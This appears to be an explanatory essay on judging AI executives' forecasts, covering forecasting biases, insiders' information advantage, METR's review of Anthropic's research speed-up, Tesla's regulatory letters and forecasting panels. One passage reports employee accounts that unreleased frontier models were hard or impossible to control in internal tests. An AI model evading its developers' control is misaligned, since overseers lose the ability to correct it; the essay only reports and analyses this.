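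US securities law is stricter about statements of present fact than about predictions. In February 2026, the Ninth Circuit let part of a case against the toy company Funko proceed because Funko had allegedly described problems as mere risks after they had already happened, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An executive who wants to exaggerate therefore has a legal reason to exaggerate what the company will do rather than what it has already done.

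### Sincere error

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects usually run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56, or 1.6 times as long. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days. The students had no investors to impress, so they are unlikely to have given early dates for strategic reasons.

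The usual explanation is that people plan by imagining the steps to success and pay too little attention to how similar projects have gone. Suppose the folding robot needs ten independent advances, each with a 90% chance of arriving on schedule. Each step looks safe, but the chance that all ten arrive on time is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

A factor of 1.6 is close to the factor of about two found in many famous self-driving predictions. The planning fallacy could account for much of that delay without any dishonesty, though writing a thesis is a much more familiar task than inventing a driverless car. It less convincingly explains factors of five or more, or deadlines that stay a year away for a decade.

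Executives are also far too sure of their forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed ten years of quarterly surveys that asked senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, to predict the American stock market's return over the next year. They gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. The return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 forecasts it did so only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, compared with 42.2 points for the middle 80% of past returns.

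Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey replied, and forecasting the stock market is different from forecasting their own work. But executives whose ranges for the market were too narrow also gave overly narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. Their firms also tended to invest more and carry more debt, which suggests that they acted on their beliefs.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey data and found that the average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5%. The executives' ranges were too narrow but centred in roughly the right place, so the surveys do not show that executives are too optimistic. If their predictions about technology followed the same pattern, about as many technologies would arrive before the predicted date as after it.

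Technology projects have much more room to run late than early. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of taking two years to develop, a 30% chance of taking three and a 20% chance of hitting a serious problem and taking eight. The average is 3.5 years. An executive so overconfident that they consider only the most likely outcome will predict two years, so the average wait will be 1.75 times as long as predicted. Overconfidence can therefore produce early predictions even if the executive has no preference for good news.

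Executives are slow to correct the problem with experience. When the return fell outside their range, the finance executives widened the next one by about two percentage points on average, though they needed to widen it by nearly thirty. The more often they had missed, the less they adjusted, and by the ninth miss Boutros and colleagues found no widening. Promotion may also favor overconfident managers. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that such managers take large risks and so end up either at the top or out of a job, while more careful ones stay in the middle.

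Competition seems to reduce overoptimism in forecasts. Fisman's *The Effect of Foreign Competition on Forecasting Bias* used surveys of firms in five African countries and found that sales forecasts were more overoptimistic at firms without foreign competitors. The mistaken forecasts also affected how these firms managed their inventory, so the firms probably believed them.

Good evidence supports both optimism and incentives as explanations. People's predictions tend to run early even when they have nothing to gain, and managers' predictions also shift with their incentives. The best way to separate the two explanations for a particular executive is to compare the executive's public statements with what the company tells someone who can punish it for exaggerating. Musk's public dates differed enough from Tesla's letters to its regulator to suggest that optimism wasn't the only cause, although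 the company defended his dates as extrapolation.

### Early dates as a way to speed up work

Some executives would reject both explanations and say that an early date is a management tool. Suppose a robot would take five years to develop at a comfortable pace. The chief executive announces it for two years from now, the staff hurry, and it works after four. The robot took twice as long as predicted, a delay factor of 2, but it arrived a year sooner than it would have without the announcement. A poor forecasting record is therefore consistent with this defence.

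Motivating staff is a better reason for setting an ambitious deadline than for announcing it publicly. A chief executive could give staff the ambitious date and investors a more realistic one, unless staff hurry because they fear public embarrassment. That pressure should fade once they have seen several deadlines missed without consequences.

### Reasons to name a later date

Some incentives encourage silence or caution. In Ofek and Turut's model, an established company keeps quiet about a product it is developing if it is good at forecasting the market and has little to gain from telling customers early. They call this "suddenware". Managers in concentrated industries gave low profit forecasts for a similar reason. A company may also play down a coming capability if it expects regulators to restrict it. Such restraint is hard to detect because nobody can count the predictions executives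 decide not to make.

The risk of being sued has a more visible effect on forecasts. The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with a company's first public sale of shares, and Rose notes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies do not share their projections in these sales. Rogers and Stocken cite a 1995 study that found managers' forecasts were unbiased when their firms were raising capital and the threat of lawsuits was severe. If early dates came only from sincere error, a greater risk of lawsuits should not eliminate them.

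The risk of investor lawsuits is growing for AI companies. Investors filed seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Cooley (2026). This may make executives of listed companies more careful, or they may just add longer disclaimers.

### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

Leaders of AI companies often say that their technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their defenders argue that such warnings deserve extra weight because they go against the speaker's interest by frightening customers and inviting regulation, and because few other industries describe their products this way.

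Critics reply that such warnings flatter the company. Only a very powerful machine could threaten humanity, so investors may infer that the company is about to build one. Rules written in response could also burden small competitors more than large companies. In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with AI models that anyone can download and use.

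Companies can profit from warnings, as critics say, but that doesn't mean executives invented the danger for that purpose. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. Many academics with no AI product to sell also signed the 2023 statement. They have some stake in the issue, since universities and think tanks become more important when people need guidance about a dangerous technology, but they don't share the companies' commercial motives. And if a speaker would issue a warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence for or against the danger.

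Most warnings combine two claims, that very capable AI is coming soon and that it may be hard to control. Executives also make the first claim to raise money, so repeating it in a warning adds little credibility. The second is less appealing to customers and deserves more weight, especially when a company reports a specific failure of its own product that outsiders would not have discovered. A general warning about the whole industry does a company much less harm, because it applies equally to every competitor.

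## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

Correcting an executive's statement for bias is only worthwhile if the executive knows something the public doesn't. An AI company's leaders can see how unreleased models perform, how the latest training runs are going, what employees achieve with the newest tools, and how much computing power the company has ordered. METR, the organisation that times AI models on software tasks, got rare access to such material when it examined Anthropic in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes data on pretraining (learning from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), test scores for internal models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

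Insiders can also run a model on far more computing power than a customer would pay for. Mowshowitz reprints a loose estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that the companies use about 10,000 times as much. Even if that is much too high, an insider may know what a model can do with more computing power than anyone outside has tried.

### How many months ahead are they?

AI companies seldom announce when they finish a model, so outsiders usually have to infer the gap between completion and release. The gap is clear for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released seven months later, in March 2023. Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives only a minimum length for the gap.

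| Model | First sign that it existed | Release or announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI announced test results on 20 December 2024 | Released on 16 April 2025, after changes | At least 3.8 months |
| An experimental OpenAI model | Gold-medal score on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problems, announced that July | OpenAI said it would not release such mathematical ability for several months | Several months, as planned |
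| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Research staff rated its usefulness in March 2026 | Announced on 7 April 2026 | At least a week |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | METR tested it over ten business days | About 1 September 2026 | At least two weeks |
| A research version of Claude | An Anthropic mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Unreleased in late November | Still open |

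A reasonable estimate is that insiders have a major model four months before the public does, though the true average could easily be two or eight. The shortest gaps in the table are weak evidence, because a model must exist for some time before anyone can survey its users or send it to a tester. Some outsiders also see a model before the public does. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model and its scores on 212 benchmarks, received answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee.

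The gap between what insiders and outsiders know may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, but that these models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

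The sources were anonymous and did not quantify "far more powerful", so we can't estimate the lead in months from this reporting. It is still fairly strong evidence of a large gap, because there were many sources and the mathematical results are public. Neither company disputed the gap in its reply to Mills. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. If the companies delay or withhold models, their leaders will know more about what AI can do than anyone who judges progress by product launches.

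### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

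Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

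That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

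Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Internal data on unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and adding the latest of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. At that rate, a lead of four calendar months equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace.

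METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI's help with research, but called this a very uncertain judgment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. METR gave little weight to informal emoji polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

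Outside readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important redactions as far as it could without revealing what they hid, and conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

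The answer was not obvious to insiders either. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up in the company's research came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up this research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

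Anthropic addressed the same question in a risk report published in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the company's position as being that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

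The public statement was compatible with 1.97, but readers could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

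Anthropic later moved closer to METR's view. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

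So in August, insiders knew more than they said, and the public statement made progress look slower than the private one did. Executives are usually accused of the opposite. But Anthropic did not hide the whole trend. Its risk report gave outsiders the right direction, though too little idea of the size. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing a lot that it didn't have to. In September, Amodei publicly named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

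The size of the speed-up surprised many outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because he had believed the companies' public warnings.

#### What outsiders could have worked out

Anthropic had published one useful clue, an eightfold rise in the code its engineers merged. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. He warned that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

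Cotra's analysis helps to show how informative that clue was. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so faster researchers speed up only part of it. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the effective labour makes discovery only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Cotra's assumptions imply that better methods account for between half and two thirds of progress, so overall progress would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

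That is close to what Greenblatt expected. Kwa's figure was a minimum, so it didn't rule out a doubling, but nobody could have inferred a doubling from it without more information. Cotra also worked backward, estimating that researchers would have to be about ten times as productive to double the overall pace, partly because good ideas get harder to find. That estimate is close to the 12 in the staff polls, though both numbers are rough.

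Inside information can also be poor. By May 2026, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. One problem was a survey of the company's staff, because the sample was small and people, including laboratory staff, find it difficult to estimate how much AI helps them.

### What Tesla told California

Anthropic's leaders knew more than they said in public. At Tesla, Musk's public claims went well beyond what his engineers and lawyers were telling a regulator. In October 2020 Tesla began testing City Streets with a small group of drivers. The feature steers through junctions and on ordinary roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, asked Tesla what the feature was.

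A Tesla lawyer, Eric Williams, replied in December that Tesla didn't expect significant changes that would make the software responsible for the driving. He wrote that the final release of City Streets would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" system, which a person must supervise (reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*). The following month, Musk told investors he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year (Insurance Journal, 2021).

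On 9 March 2021, California DMV officials asked CJ Moore of Tesla about Elon Musk's talk of reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) identified Moore as a director of the company's Autopilot software. In a memo of the call, included in records that the California DMV (2021) released, an official wrote, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Musk was extrapolating from a rate of improvement, and Tesla's staff couldn't say whether that rate would get the cars to Level 5 in time.

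The memo also indicates how far Tesla was from a higher level of automation, which would require something like one or two million miles of driving per driver intervention. The whole test fleet of 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees, had covered just over 153,000 miles with the feature. To show with 95% confidence that drivers step in less than once per million miles, Tesla would have needed about three million miles without an intervention. That is about twenty times what the fleet had driven, so even a perfect record could not have established what Musk was predicting.

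The correspondence does not simply show Tesla lying in public and telling the truth in private. Tesla had a reason to make modest claims to the DMV, because cars at Level 3 or above need permits. Electrek argued that Williams's letter didn't contradict Musk, since it described one feature and Tesla could add a more capable one later. The memo contains an official's summary of what Moore said, and the DMV redacted part of it. But Moore's assessment was consistent with the mileage, and Musk missed his deadline.

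The California DMV released the memo on 6 May 2021 after a public records request from PlainSite, a group that publishes legal documents. Anyone following Musk's forecast therefore had almost eight months to discount it before the deadline. The DMV later formally accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could operate autonomously when they could not.

### Why the advantage shrinks with the horizon

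An executive who predicts what the next model will do may already have seen the model do it. Such a prediction is closer to a report than a forecast, and it deserves a lot of weight when the executive has no strong reason to exaggerate. When an executive predicts that a capability will arrive in five years, the date depends mostly on discoveries that even insiders have not made yet.

Insiders' early access to information helps them less the further ahead they forecast. Suppose that each month brings an independent surprise in AI progress, of the same typical size, and that outsiders' newest information is four months older than insiders'. An insider forecasting h months ahead faces h months of surprises, while an outsider faces h + 4. Because the variances of independent errors add, the insider's typical error is √(h / (h + 4)) times the outsider's. It is 42% smaller for a forecast two months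 ahead, 23% smaller at six months and 3% smaller at five years.

This assumes that insiders only see further along the same trend. METR's findings suggest that they may also know that progress has sped up. Suppose an outsider expects progress at 1.3 times the old pace and an insider knows that it is 1.9 times. After a year, their forecasts will differ by about seven months of progress at the old pace, which is more than the insider's original head start. The gap will keep growing for as long as the faster pace lasts.

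Insiders' advantage is probably greatest over the next year or two. Nobody at Anthropic knows whether the pace will hold for five years, since that depends on whether ideas run out, computing power becomes scarce or governments intervene. Outsiders could also use METR's estimate once METR had published it. OpenAI forecast that AI would make significant discoveries in 2028, but AI made them in 2026, which suggests that a company can badly misjudge its own progress little more than two years ahead. Plans for computing power probably extend furthest, because data centres take years to build, but they are a more reliable guide to how much a company will spend than to what the spending will achieve.

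Executives have less of an advantage in predicting what other firms will do. They see their own sales and how customers use their products, which helps them predict the next few quarters. But a hospital's managers know more about its budget, its legal worries and the patience of its nurses than an AI company does. The AI company's own staff are also a misleading sample, because they are unusually skilled with AI and much of their work is code that a computer can test. Executives can misjudge even their own firms, as John Krafcik did when he overestimated Waymo's growth.

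#### Former employees

People who have left a laboratory offer a partial check on its executives' predictions, because they have seen inside it and no longer speak for it. Three well-known researchers who left OpenAI between February and May 2024 have since made forecasts that range from 2027 to 2045. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In autumn 2025, Andrej Karpathy said it was about a decade away, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave five to twenty years for a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people.

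Some of that spread comes from different definitions, and Karpathy and Sutskever spoke more than a year after Aschenbrenner. They were not disinterested either, as Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund and Sutskever went on to run a rival AI company. Still, three people who had seen the same company's research at nearly the same time disagreed by up to 18 years, so what they saw can't have settled the question.

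Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that same spring, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. By November 2026, Cotra thought that naively extrapolating METR's findings pointed to superintelligence arriving even earlier than the *AI 2027* team had projected.

#### How to test the argument

A direct test of this argument would compare insiders' and outsiders' errors on the same questions, answered on the same day, at each forecast horizon. If the argument is right, insiders should do clearly better at six months and hardly better at five years. A large insider advantage at five years would refute it. Questions about other firms' use of AI should go in a separate group, because insiders should have little advantage on them even at short horizons.

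The laboratories could provide some of the evidence without revealing current secrets. Anthropic already forecasts how its future models will perform, so it could file each forecast with an auditor and publish it after the model is released, along with the date staff first used the model. A stricter experiment would give the confidential data to a random half of a group of experienced forecasters and measure how much it improved their predictions.

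## Have trend lines and forecasting panels done better?

Someone who distrusts executives' dates can instead extrapolate from past results or ask a panel of forecasters. People who use these methods usually have no product to sell or investors to impress, which removes one source of error. But several panels have made large errors in the opposite direction.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a steady percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. As a forecasting rule, Wright's law is:

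cost = a × (total ever made)^(−w)

Moore's law began with transistors, but forecasters use a general version in which cost falls by a steady percentage every year:

cost = b × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, a and b set the starting level, and the forecaster estimates the rates w and m from past data. If w is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. If total output also doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and the two laws give the same forecast.

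Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They picked a past year, fitted each rule to the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law was close behind because the total output of almost every product had grown roughly exponentially. One rule that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

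The errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow this way. They treated each year's change in cost as a steady drift plus a random shock, and tested the idea with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew roughly in line with this formula:

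average squared error ∝ τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. When m is 5, the right-hand side is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead, so the typical error is √(30 / 1.2) = 5 times as large at ten years. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

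These tests make the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), a similar study of 51 products, tested Wright's law by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production, which in practice the forecaster has to guess. The forecaster also has to assume how much manufacturers in different regions learn from each other. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, different assumptions about this can give very different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

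Expert panels have done worse than these simple rules. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from both with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The rules' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges were more likely to contain the true cost. But both the rules and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology, so correcting for optimism would have made most of these forecasts worse. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many forecasts for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

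Neither law can predict when a new kind of machine will first work. Nobody has sold fusion electricity, for instance, so there are no past prices to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a partial solution. Experts are poor at estimating the cost of new technologies, but they can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each unit needs customising. Researchers can then estimate the new technology's costs from the record of technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, these cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. A forecaster could ask fusion physicists the same questions about a reactor instead of asking them for a date.

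### AI trend lines in 2026

The best-known trend line in AI tracks METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

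A doubling time gives a forecast directly:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

The result depends heavily on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time for each of three starting years. It also put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. Extending each trend from that model gives these forecasts:

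| Trend since | Doubling time | Implied horizon, 7 April 2026 | Implied horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 11 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | About 120 hours |

Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so only the fastest trend came close.

Cotra had mostly relied on the slower trend. In January she calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and her 80th percentile at about 40. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In March she raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

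METR's test can no longer settle whether she was right the second time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

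The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found a kink in the relationship between task length and difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Doubling a task's length therefore doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, which makes a straight trend line less meaningful.

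Progress on other measures also sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's horizon, had outpaced a single straight-line trend from 2023. The best fit used one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they may be weak evidence of progress in other work.

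In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, above the previous record of 169 and above even the steeper trend line for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautioned that this was only one data point.

The acceleration surprised forecasters who already expected very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped write *AI 2027*, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in August the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. They then inferred a factor of 1.7 from METR's study of Anthropic. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They may be overreacting, because METR would not have been surprised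 by a total speed-up as low as 1.3. Still, their update shows how much one release of inside information can change a forecast built on public trends.

### The AI Digest survey

In the weeks around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
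|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
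| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The second figure in two of the rows is the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of this timing. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The RE-Bench result is also less exact than it looks, since it covers only five of the seven problems and nobody had tested some of the strongest models.

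The forecasters did worst on revenue, partly because AI Digest gave them an outdated starting figure. The companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters underestimated revenue even though they were AI enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They overestimated public concern by a factor of more than three.

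The forecasters judged their own uncertainty much better than the finance executives who forecast the stock market. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it, compared with 36% of the finance executives' ranges. For revenue, only 58% did. But the two groups forecast different things, and giving a range was optional, so the more careful forecasters may have been more likely to give one.

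On the five test-score questions, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### Panels that expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

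Events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone would not prove much. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the tournament's participants also underestimated progress on three other tests, covering competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects, and understanding long texts. The superforecasters had the least commercial stake in AI, yet they gave the true Olympiad outcome only about a quarter of the probability that the specialists gave it.

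Surveys of AI researchers contain larger errors. In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was that AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. That result came a little over nine years after the survey, a delay factor of about 0.28. Proportionally, the error is as large as many that executives made by predicting too early.

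The researchers' forecasts for human-level AI have also been unstable. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of it by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is an obvious reason, but if one product can move the median forecast by 13 years, the earlier figure deserved little confidence.

#### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is not wholly independent of the industry, but its forecasts have been far more cautious than those of the AI companies' leaders.

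Late that year, the panel forecast AI's best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models solved one each, and three different problems between them, so the jump was smaller than the headline suggests. Even so, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate is 15% to 58%, all of which is above the experts' forecast for 2026.

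In spring 2026, the panel raised its forecast of AI's importance somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute again asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

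Their short-range forecasts were soon out of date again. The survey asked for the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when it opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. AI had therefore made most of the progress that the experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

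They also forecast when this measure would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR finds similar trends at 80% and 50% reliability. At its doubling times since 2023 and 2024, going from 3.1 hours to eight would take four to six months, which would put the date in the second half of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but progress would have to slow abruptly for the experts' median forecast to be right.

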